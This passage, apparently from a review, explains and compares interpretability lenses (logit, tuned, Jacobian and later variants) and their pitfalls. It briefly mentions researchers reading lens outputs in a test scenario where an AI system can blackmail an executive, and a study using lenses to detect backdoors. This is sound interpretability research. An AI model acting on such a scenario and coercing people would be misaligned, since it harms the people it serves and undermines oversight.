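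The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, not to show what the state contains now. It can therefore produce an answer the model has not yet worked out, if the state's current contents make that answer predictable.

Suppose a model is asked to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. Let the first entry of the state stand for "Mars" and the second for "red". Partway through the model, the state is (2, 0) for prompts about Mars and (0, 0) for other prompts. A later layer then looks up the colour by adding 3 to the second entry whenever the first is above 1. The final state for a Mars prompt is (2, 3), so the model outputs "red".

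A tuned lens can match these outputs perfectly by adding 1.5 times the first entry to the second. It then maps (2, 0) to (2, 3) and ranks "red" first, even though the model hasn't done the lookup yet. The readout accurately predicts the output, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a record of what the model has computed so far.

A lens built from the Jacobian instead puts "Mars" at the top. At both 0 and 2, a tiny change in the first entry doesn't move it across the threshold, so the later layer's output stays the same and the Jacobian is the identity.

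| Reading of the state (2, 0) | Mars | red |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 2 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 2 | 3 |
| Jacobian, lookup with a threshold | 2 | 0 |
| Jacobian, lookup proportional to the first entry | 2 | 3 |
| Model's final state | 2 | 3 |

The fourth row of the table shows how the Jacobian's readout can also skip ahead. If the later layer simply added 1.5 times the first entry, the model's outputs would be the same, but the Jacobian would include the lookup. A Jacobian separates what a layer encodes from what later layers compute from it only where that later computation responds weakly to small changes.

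*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) argues for using Jacobians because linear regression from one state to a later one picks up every concept that tends to accompany the current one. A Jacobian measures what would change if the current concept were slightly stronger, and the review argues that such a small change doesn't trigger further processing. We think this last claim is right for steps with thresholds but too strong in general, for the reason in the table.

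If hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), Stein's lemma would make the average Jacobian equal to the regression matrix, so the choice between the methods would not matter. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The Mars example is also far from Gaussian, because its first entry takes only two values.

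### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a lens built from Jacobians. They were looking for the concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so next. They argue that these concepts form a shared workspace for reasoning, but the lens doesn't depend on that claim.

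For a given layer, they take the Jacobian from the state at one position to the final state at the same position or a later one. They average it over all such pairs of positions and over about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. If J̄ is the average, the lens is

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(norm(J̄ h) · U)

Setting J̄ to the identity gives the logit lens. In the toy model, J̄ is the swap, so the Jacobian lens maps (1, 2) to (2, 1) and correctly shows Paris.

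For each prompt, computing J̄ takes a forward pass and then a backward pass for each entry of the final state. GPT2-xl, whose stream is 1,600 numbers wide, needs 1.6 million backward passes for 1,000 prompts, though a program can run many of them together. After that, each readout takes a single matrix multiplication. By default, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts.

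The Jacobian lens combines the forward readout with gradient attribution. If we ignore normalisation, the score of token t is uₜ · J̄ h, which is the formula for gradient times activation with an average Jacobian in place of the current prompt's. The score also equals (J̄ᵀ uₜ) · h, where J̄ᵀ uₜ is the gradient that a backward pass from the logit of token t would produce at this layer, averaged over many prompts. The lens has one such vector for every token in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by the dot product of their vectors with the current state h. The analyst doesn't have to choose a target token, because the lens scores all of them. The backward lens also uses gradients, but it reads the gradient itself as tokens, while the Jacobian lens uses gradients to read a state from the forward pass.

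The logit lens estimates which token comes next, while the Jacobian lens includes later positions and so estimates which tokens the state makes more likely now or later in the text. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later one, and only 128 of them, less than 2%, pair a position with itself. Those few pairs can still account for much of the effect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites work by Yan and colleagues, who found that most of the effect falls on nearby positions.

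### What averaging removes

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian across prompts because the Jacobian for one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word when a direction is active and how the model uses that direction in that particular prompt. If a concept's direction makes "spider" more likely in most contexts and "eight" more likely only in questions about legs, the average should mostly keep the link to "spider".

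Averaging Jacobians can also give a result that no prompt produces. Suppose the toy model's last layer swaps the two entries in half of all prompts and leaves them alone in the other half. Every entry of the average Jacobian is then ½, and the lens maps (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5), a tie between Paris and Rome. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual and average Jacobians in four open models and found that the averages also looked different from the individual matrices.

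Their theory identifies what survives. For a direction v in the state, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three numbers:

length of J̄ v = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the change in the final state after a nudge to the state along v. Lag coherence, between 0 and 1, is high if the nudge has a similar effect at each later position. A direction encoding the document's topic would score high, while one encoding the current word's part of speech would score low, since part of speech changes from word to word. Context coherence, also between 0 and 1, is high if the effect is similar in different prompts. In the half-swapping model, a nudge along (1, 1) has the same effect with or without the swap, so its context coherence is 1. A nudge along (1, −1) has opposite effects in the two cases, so its context coherence is 0. These opposite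 effects cancel in the average, which therefore loses the difference between the two entries, and that difference is what separates Paris from Rome.

Ostrow and colleagues checked these predictions on a small transformer and an idealised predictor, both of which had to track hidden variables in artificial sequences. When they changed how persistent or consistent each variable was, they could predict how strongly the lens would respond to it. This is good evidence for the mathematics, but it doesn't show how many of a large model's important features are coherent in this sense. A model may rely heavily on a feature whose effect reverses with context (they give the example of telling a model that "today is opposite day"), and the Jacobian lens would tend to miss it.

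### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compare the Jacobian lens with the logit and tuned lenses in an appendix, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept, always a single token that is not in the prompt and is not the model's next output. The sets cover facts that take more than one step, arithmetic with several operations, prompts in other languages, misspelled words, passages that suggest an unnamed concept, and rhymes that the model has to plan.

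In one example, the answer is "red" and the intermediate step is "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" in the lower 58% of the model. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up and ranked "Mars" lower, if at all, as one would expect from a lens trained to predict the output.

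*J-Space* (2026), an explanation of the method by a contributor to the Hugging Face website, gives a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 of 34. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

To score the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as recovered at k if it appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results across values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and unnamed concepts, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing in two sets, where the researchers read the state at a full stop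 or a line break. The tuned lens predicts the next token, which reveals little about the concept at those positions.

The appendix shows these scores as charts. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, gives numbers from a separate run on the same six sets of prompts, using the best rank across layers 1 to 23.

| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
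| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Other languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Rhymes | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The ordering agrees with the appendix, but both lenses score close to zero on the last two sets. A single run from an informal source is weak evidence, but it suggests that the size of the advantage depends on the task and that there are some intermediates neither lens can recover.

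Another weakness is that the scoring method gives a lens credit if the right token appears at any layer, without penalizing irrelevant tokens at other layers. The researchers knew which concept to look for, but someone using the lens on a new prompt has to pick the useful tokens out of the full list without that knowledge. The review likewise calls for data on false positives.

The second comparison uses interventions, so it is more informative about faithfulness. Each lens assigns a direction in the state to every token. On multi-step facts, Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate concept and measured the change in the model's output. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. They also swapped one intermediate concept for another by exchanging the state's components along the two directions.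 Replacing "spider" with "ant", for example, changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to a question about legs from 8 to 6. In models of three sizes, swaps produced the expected new answer substantially more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other lenses.

Barez and colleagues go further and say the logit and tuned lenses are of little value for interventions. The appendix supports a weaker conclusion, because the directions from these lenses still had about half the effect on multi-step facts.

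The order reverses for predicting the next token. The tuned lens is closest to the model's output at every layer, as its training would suggest, while the Jacobian lens is further from it than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a benefit because they want to see intermediates rather than predictions of the output. No lens is therefore best for every purpose, and the tuned lens is the better choice for someone who wants to stop the computation early and use the prediction so far.

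The appendix also shows that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's better predictions came from adding the same vector, the constant b, to every state. The lens's matrix left the directions for tokens almost unchanged from the logit lens, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the readouts of the two lenses became nearly identical. At those depths, the tuned lens corrects a bias towards certain tokens, which improves prediction but doesn't recover information stored in other directions. The Jacobian lens does no better in this region, where its readouts are mostly noise.

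### How much of the gain comes from later tokens?

Anthropic asked an outside researcher, who audits Google's Gemini models, to review the paper. The reviewer accepts that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens at finding intermediates and finds the appendix persuasive, but attributes most of the measured advantage to the later positions in the average. Versions of the lens that use the current position alone scored only slightly above the logit lens.

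The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows why later positions help. The model retrieves facts about Jordan at the word "Jordan", before the rest of the prompt determines which one it will need. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up a few words later, so a lens that includes later positions can find it where a lens limited to the next word may miss it.

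Gurnee and colleagues interpret the same experiments differently. They describe their results as fairly consistent across versions of the lens, and present the method as a correction for changes of representation between layers. This doesn't directly contradict the review, but it gives a different explanation of why the lens works. If most of the gain comes from including later tokens, then the logit lens was limited on these tasks mainly because it covers only the next token, and the mismatch between layers would matter less.

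We can't settle this from the scores, because they count a concept as found if it appears at any layer. Most intermediates are still present in the late layers, where the logit lens works well, so a lens that finds them earlier scores no higher for it. Gurnee and colleagues did find that the version restricted to the current position looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers, as the review notes. We think the mismatch is real, since the logit lens fails outright on models such as BLOOM, but the six sets of prompts are weak evidence of how much it matters in Claude. Scores for each layer, with and without later positions, would be a better test.

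The reviewer and two colleagues also tried to repeat the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to build the lens. They reproduced the findings for other languages and misspelled words. They also counted the unnamed concepts as a success, despite low scores, because related words ranked much higher than others. They could not reproduce the results for rhymes and arithmetic, possibly because they made mistakes or because the model was weaker. On multi-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate in every comparison, so swapping the intermediate may have worked only because it resembles the answer ("France" and "Paris", for instance, have related directions). The review describes the core claims as replicated. That seems fair for the claim that readable intermediates exist, but the support for the detailed comparison is mixed.

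Building a useful lens can take far fewer than 1,000 prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough to beat both other lenses, and that adding more brought modest gains. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, the reviewer's team built a lens from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

### A negative result on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 strongly favored the logit lens over the Jacobian lens. For 60 new prompts, the tester checked how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the median rank was 220 for the Jacobian lens and 221 for the logit lens.

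The tester is a self-described beginner who used AI to write all the code, but two checks make a programming error less likely. The program reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the Jacobian, and the computed slopes matched the effect of real small changes to the network to within one part in a million. The number of prompts averaged doesn't seem to be the problem either, since a new lens built from 150 prompts gave almost the same result as the first, which used 30.

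The choice of measure matters more. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was worst at predicting the model's next token, in a model where it was best at finding intermediates. Their account therefore implies a poor score on next-token prediction. The GPT-2 test had no prompts with known intermediates, so it didn't repeat the comparison that the case for the lens depends on.

The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, as nostalgebraist's readouts showed. This leaves little mismatch between layers for a Jacobian to correct, and averaging the Jacobian can still add noise. Models this small may do less multi-step reasoning, which would leave fewer intermediate results for a lens to find.

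The tester also measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places further on. This result is harder to set aside, because the measure is closer to what the Jacobian lens is for. The Jacobian lens was again behind, by about 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small (a nat is a unit of log probability, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000). The gap was smaller in GPT-2 medium at all five distances, at 5.0 nats for the first place and 7.3 for the fifth. The tester saw this widening with distance in the larger model as a sign that the gap grows with scale, though the gap was larger in the smaller model. We can't infer much about larger models from two small ones in the same family, so we take the result as good evidence that the Jacobian lens is a poor choice for GPT-2, but as little evidence about models like Claude.

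The test is perhaps most useful for showing how token frequency can inflate a lens's score. A lens can rank the correct token highly by always favouring common tokens, since those are often correct. Both lenses favour common tokens partly because of the learned offset in the final normalisation. The offset's contribution to each token's score had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. At the earliest layer, subtracting that contribution moved the correct token's median rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens stayed ahead at every layer, but much of its apparent accuracy in the early layers had come from the offset.

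In another trial, the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the average Jacobian and set the rest to zero. The Jacobian lens then won at 7 of the 11 layers in GPT-2 small. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The remaining numbers mostly belonged to a few entries of the state that are extremely large for almost any input. Someone who didn't look at the tokens would have mistaken this result for an improvement. Any comparison of lenses by rank should therefore include a baseline that ignores the prompt and lists tokens by frequency.

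### Changing how the average is made

The early positions in each prompt also affect the average. When the GPT-2 tester left out the first 32 positions, the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers improved from about 8,300 to about 400. It still did worse than the logit lens, but the twentyfold improvement shows how easily unusual positions can distort the matrix. Anthropic's published code leaves out the first 16 positions for this reason, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* explains.

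Two later lenses change the average more thoroughly. One of them, the R-lens, is based on the idea that errors build up as the backward pass goes through many layers, which would explain the noise in early readouts. It borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. Like Golden's detached Jacobian, it freezes the normalisation scales and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. In gated MLPs, where the output is a product of two branches, it gives each branch half the credit. The rest of the procedure is the same as for the Jacobian lens.

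The R-lens's developers tested it on tasks like those in the Anthropic paper and averaged the scores over layers, so a lens scores higher if it finds a concept earlier. The R-lens did better than the Jacobian lens on every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested, where it had no advantage. The gain increased with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't show it until layer 14. For the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, but the Jacobian lens never found it at that position.

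Very early readouts can be ambiguous. "Japan" at layer 2 could be a step in answering the question or an association that "sushi" brings with it in any sentence. The developers therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on 30 multi-step questions and measured how far accuracy fell. On nearly all models, it fell much more when they removed the R-lens's direction than when they removed the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's. This shows that the directions matter to the answer, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because removing part of what "sushi" means could also make the answer wrong. It would be more convincing to swap "Japan" for another country in the early layers and check whether the model names that country's capital.

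The R-lens's numbers do not measure the effects of small changes, because freezing the nonlinear factor gives the wrong slope, as it did for the Swish function. An R-lens direction may be more useful in practice, but it lacks the direct causal meaning that was the reason for using a Jacobian.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens adds a way to choose which contexts to rely on. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* describes it, the lens sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters of similar activations and computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, using a backward pass with relevance rules like those of the R-lens. It then adds the eight matrices with weights that can be negative. Ayonrinde and Lindsey fit the weights on questions with known intermediate steps, such as identifying the heart when asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Clusters that give incoherent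 readouts receive small or negative weights.

The result is still one matrix per layer, applied to every state, so it can't fit both kinds of prompt in the model that swaps its entries in half of all prompts. Clustering could separate the two kinds, and the weights could give one more influence. The lens would then be right for that half and wrong for the other, which may be better than a tie on every prompt.

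Fitting on labelled questions also carries some of the tuned lens's risk, since a lens trained to show intermediates may show them too readily. The risk is smaller here because the fit chooses only eight numbers per layer, compared with about 2.6 million for a tuned lens on a model as wide as GPT2-xl. When *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* used the lenses to look for backdoors, the ordinary Jacobian lens often showed the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and the J++-lens mostly avoided this. The paper used a single 4-billion-parameter model, so it can't show whether the improvement holds at other sizes.

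## What a token in the readout proves, and what its absence proves

A better lens still produces only a list of tokens, and someone has to decide what the list means. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the Jacobian lens shows "spider" partway through the model. People usually reason from such a readout in four steps:

1. "Spider" ranks near the top of the readout.
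2. So the state encodes the concept of a spider.
3. So later layers use that concept.
4. So the concept explains why the model answered "8".

We know the conclusion is correct for this prompt only because an intervention, swapping "spider" for "ant", changed the answer to "6". Each inference marked by "so" fails in some known cases, and the inference from a missing token to a missing cause is even weaker.

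### When the rank doesn't reflect the concept

A token's high score can have causes other than the concept it stands for. The final normalisation's offset raises the scores of common tokens, an activation that raises one token's score also raises the scores of tokens with similar unembedding vectors, and a tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it.

Even when the score is accurate, we may misread the token. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a test scenario in which an AI system can blackmail an executive. The top tokens included "black" and "ext". By itself, "black" suggests a colour, and only someone who knows the scenario would recognise it as the start of "blackmail".

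### Content that a later layer erases

Even if the state does encode the concept, later layers may delete it before it affects anything. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components delete information to free up room in the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained for interpretability work.

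They tracked how much of a component's output remained in the stream with a projection ratio:

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

Here b is the component's output and a is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means all of the output is still in the stream, and 0 means none is. For example, if a head writes (2, 0) and the stream goes from (2, 1) to (0.2, 1), the ratio falls from 1 to 0.1.

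For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the third layer's eight heads caused the drop by together writing the reverse of 90.7% of the early head's output (the median over 300 text samples). To check that these six heads were responding to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from what the six read as their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

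A logit lens reading at the second layer therefore includes content that is almost gone one layer later. Direct logit attribution has the same problem because it attributes the early head's full output to that head and the deletion to other heads. On 30 samples, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the gap between the two leading tokens.

To exploit this, Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with the early head's output, and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the natural next word. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and direct attribution assigns a significant share of that difference to the early head. But the head's share stayed the same when they gave the head unrelated text as input. The high attributions of four other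 heads changed a great deal under the same test.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head does not directly contribute to these predictions. We would make a slightly weaker claim, because they measured the head's attribution rather than the change in the model's output. A constant push towards "bottom" could still have some effect after the erasure, but it can't explain why the model predicts "bottom" after this prompt in particular. They also chose the tokens to produce the error and studied one head in one small model, so the result shows that the error is possible but not how common it is. Comparing prompts with different correct answers, as they recommend, would reveal a head that pushes towards the same token every time.

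### Erasure in newer models

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for erasure during ordinary forward passes in seven families of open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They used cosine similarity to compare what each layer adds to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

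In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write vectors that point in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If both vectors have the same length, −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. For comparison, two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Real layer outputs are not random, but a typical case was still about three standard deviations from what independent layers would give under a baseline that accounts for this.

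The average combines different effects on individual directions. Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 strongest directions in a layer's output and used the next layer's Jacobian to estimate how that layer responds to each. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the next layer removed some directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. The 50 directions account for just over 15% of the output's variance, so the rest may behave differently.

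Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidates and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. A readout taken between the two layers could then list candidates that the next layer is about to remove. They did not test this account, and they leave decoding the removed content into recognisable concepts to future work, so it is unclear how much of what these layers remove would appear as a token in a readout.

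GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern. Much of what researchers know about the logit lens comes from GPT-2, so they may expect content to last longer in newer models than it does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corrections were most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation. Line breaks, where Gurnee and colleagues looked for planned rhymes, had 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

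### When later layers use a token to suppress it

A later layer can also use the encoded token to make that token less likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads that do this. If earlier layers favour a token that already appears in the text, such a head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. GPT-2 Small has one of these heads in its second-to-last layer and another in its last, and the Pythia models have weaker examples.

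With such a head, the first three steps of the argument can all be true: the token ranks high, the state encodes it, and a later layer uses it. But the effect on the output is the opposite of what the readout suggests.

A small example shows how the direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a text mentions John and Mary, and without a certain component, John's logit would be 1 and Mary's 2. The component adds 2 to John's logit. A later head then subtracts 3 from John's logit, but only if it is higher than Mary's.

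| | John | Mary | Probability of John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, before the later head | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Final output | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Final output without the component | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |

The component's direct effect on John's logit is +2, which puts John first in the readout. Its total effect is −1, because John's final logit is 0 with the component and 1 without it, so the component makes John less likely.

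Gradients don't reveal the component's negative effect, because a tiny change in John's logit would leave John in the lead and the later head would still subtract exactly 3. The slope is therefore 1, and gradient times activation gives the component +2, the same as direct attribution. A Jacobian lens would also rank John first. An analyst has to remove the component to find the negative effect.

### When an ablation hides a cause

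Removing a component can mislead us too, because later layers may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues worked with a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. In one case, layer 20 contributed more to the answer when they replaced the output of layer 18. Some MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers.

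The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the only reason models compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would favor models that can compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model recovers when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head with a positive direct effect improved the prediction.

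Part of the recovery, possibly 30%, needs no response from any later head or MLP. Removing a head often lowers the scale that the final normalisation divides by, from S to S′, which enlarges every remaining contribution:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros could raise the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. No later head or MLP receives that head's output, so only the normalisation could have caused the increase.

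An ablation that changes nothing can therefore have two different explanations. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a component that writes x and a later part of the network that adds f. The table uses x = 2.

| | Intact: x + f | Component removed: x + f |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The total effect is zero in both rows, although the component contributed nothing to the final output under erasure and supplied all of it under self-repair. In the self-repair case, a backup took over only when someone removed the component. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to look at what the later part adds in the intact model.

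The self-repair measurements described here used models from 2019 to 2023. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar effect in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed a layer's whole contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output instead of against it. They caution that this removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### The same token can matter in one task and not in another

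The evidence from 2025 models is about concepts rather than heads. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on each of eight short passages in different languages. For a Spanish passage, the model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through.

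"Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout at similar rates in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. After the swap, the model identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the famous author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle.

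A readout of "Spanish" therefore looks the same whether or not the task depends on it. The two tasks that didn't change don't need the "Spanish" direction at the question, but they obviously still use the language. The swap altered only the question tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage through attention.

### Causes that have no token

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens have one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own. Gurnee and colleagues measured how this affects the Jacobian lens. They wrote 126 prompts, each requiring an unspoken intermediate step whose name is one to four tokens long, and checked whether the name was in the top ten.

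The Jacobian lens did well on one-token names but much worse as names grew longer. For "photosynthesis", it could show "phot" at best. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. Swapping concepts to change the model's answers also worked significantly worse for longer names (59 pairs) than for one-token names (53 pairs).

For comparison, they built a template lens with a direction for each of about 12,700 common words. They asked Claude to write passages that stop just before a given word would appear, recorded the model's states at those points, and found the direction that best separates them from the states for other words. This lens worked about equally well for words of every length. Swapping its directions for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of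 the two names did not. So the model had usable directions for these concepts that the single-token lens had missed.

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, and a few words appear in its readouts for many unrelated texts. It can also miss concepts, because someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

The readout can also miss information that a suitable token could express. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. The model continued them with line breaks at about the right place, which requires some record of line length. Yet the Jacobian lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break.

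The numbers did appear in the readout when the model had to report the line length. In one case it answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The numbers appeared even more often when it had to give only the first letter of the count. The swap then changed "F" to "S", the correct first letter for a number in the sixties. The model can express the count in tokens, but apparently doesn't need to when it only has to break a line. It was tracking line length even when no numbers appeared in the readout.

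Images raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *What do your logits know?*, researchers at Apple asked three vision-language models to answer in one word whether a picture contained a certain object. They then trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to recover other facts about the picture. The probes recovered nearly all of these almost perfectly, including the colours of objects the question didn't mention. The main exception was the position of the object the question asked about.

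The researchers also gave the probes the tuned lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at every layer. These few numbers still contained much of the information, although less than the full states. A person reading the same scores would see only the model's choice between yes and no. A lens's scores can therefore contain information that its list of tokens doesn't show.

A successful probe is poor evidence that the concept it finds affected the answer. The colour of a background object, for example, has nothing to do with the question, so the models could probably have answered without it. A token's absence from the readout is still poor evidence that the state lacks the concept.

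The vocabulary may also be the wrong set of labels for states at image positions. Gurnee and colleagues mention a different approach, which compares the state for a piece of an image with states the model produces when it processes text. This could describe the piece by a word in context instead of an isolated token, but it would still show only that the states are similar.

### Does Patchscopes read the answer or compute it?

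Patchscopes uses the model itself to decode a hidden state, instead of the fixed list of token directions. It copies the state into a run on a different prompt, which is written to make the model describe what the state contains. The output can be several tokens long.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used Patchscopes to check the logit lens. To find when a model that writes out its reasoning has settled on an answer, they measured the probability that the lens gave to the correct answer at each step. At middle depth, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. The lens never found the answer on a step where Patchscopes missed it, so subtracting the agreement rate from 100% gives the share of steps where only Patchscopes found it, which is 24.4% at middle depth and 23.8% at the final layer.

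Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it rarely shows an answer too soon. The figures support this, provided that the two methods don't make the same errors. Whether the lens missed the answer at a quarter of the steps depends on how Patchscopes found it.

When Patchscopes copies a state into another prompt, the layers above the point of insertion still run and can add information that the state didn't contain. In the earlier example about the colour of Mars, the state (2, 0) contained "Mars" but not yet "red", and a later layer looked up the colour. If we copy that state into another prompt below the lookup layer, the model may well output "red". The logit lens would show "Mars" for the same state.

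But the lens may have missed some answers that a state already held in a direction the unembedding doesn't read. Later layers would then only have to translate them. The percentages don't distinguish translation from computation, so we would treat 24.4% as an upper limit on the share of answers that the lens missed and Patchscopes caught.

Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with tuned lens probes, and the two agreed at least 99.2% of the time in four tests. The agreement isn't conclusive, because a tuned lens learns to predict the next token, and at the end of a reasoning step that token is usually not the answer.

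A better test would copy the state into the new prompt and switch off the components that perform the lookup. If the model still outputs "red", the state must have contained the answer or some other way of reaching it. Inserting the state above the lookup layer is simpler, but a failure would be ambiguous, since the higher layers may be unable to use its format.

### Checks that can settle a case

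Swapping two concepts is usually more convincing than removing one. Almost any damage to a model can make a correct answer less likely, but random damage is unlikely to turn "8" into "6". Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two concepts, so a state with 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". On 50 factual questions with an unspoken middle step, the swap put the expected new answer first 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

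These success rates are high for such a specific prediction, but a substantial minority of swaps failed. In a related test with simpler questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the readout. A failed swap may therefore mean that the lens had the wrong direction for the concept, not that the model didn't use it.

A successful swap can also be misleading, because the direction for "spider" might already contain part of the direction for "8". The swap would then change the answer without affecting any reasoning about spiders. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the first swap had worked only by carrying part of the answer, both should have taken effect at the same depth.

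When an analyst removes a direction instead, the strength of the intervention needs attention. Li and colleagues use the formula

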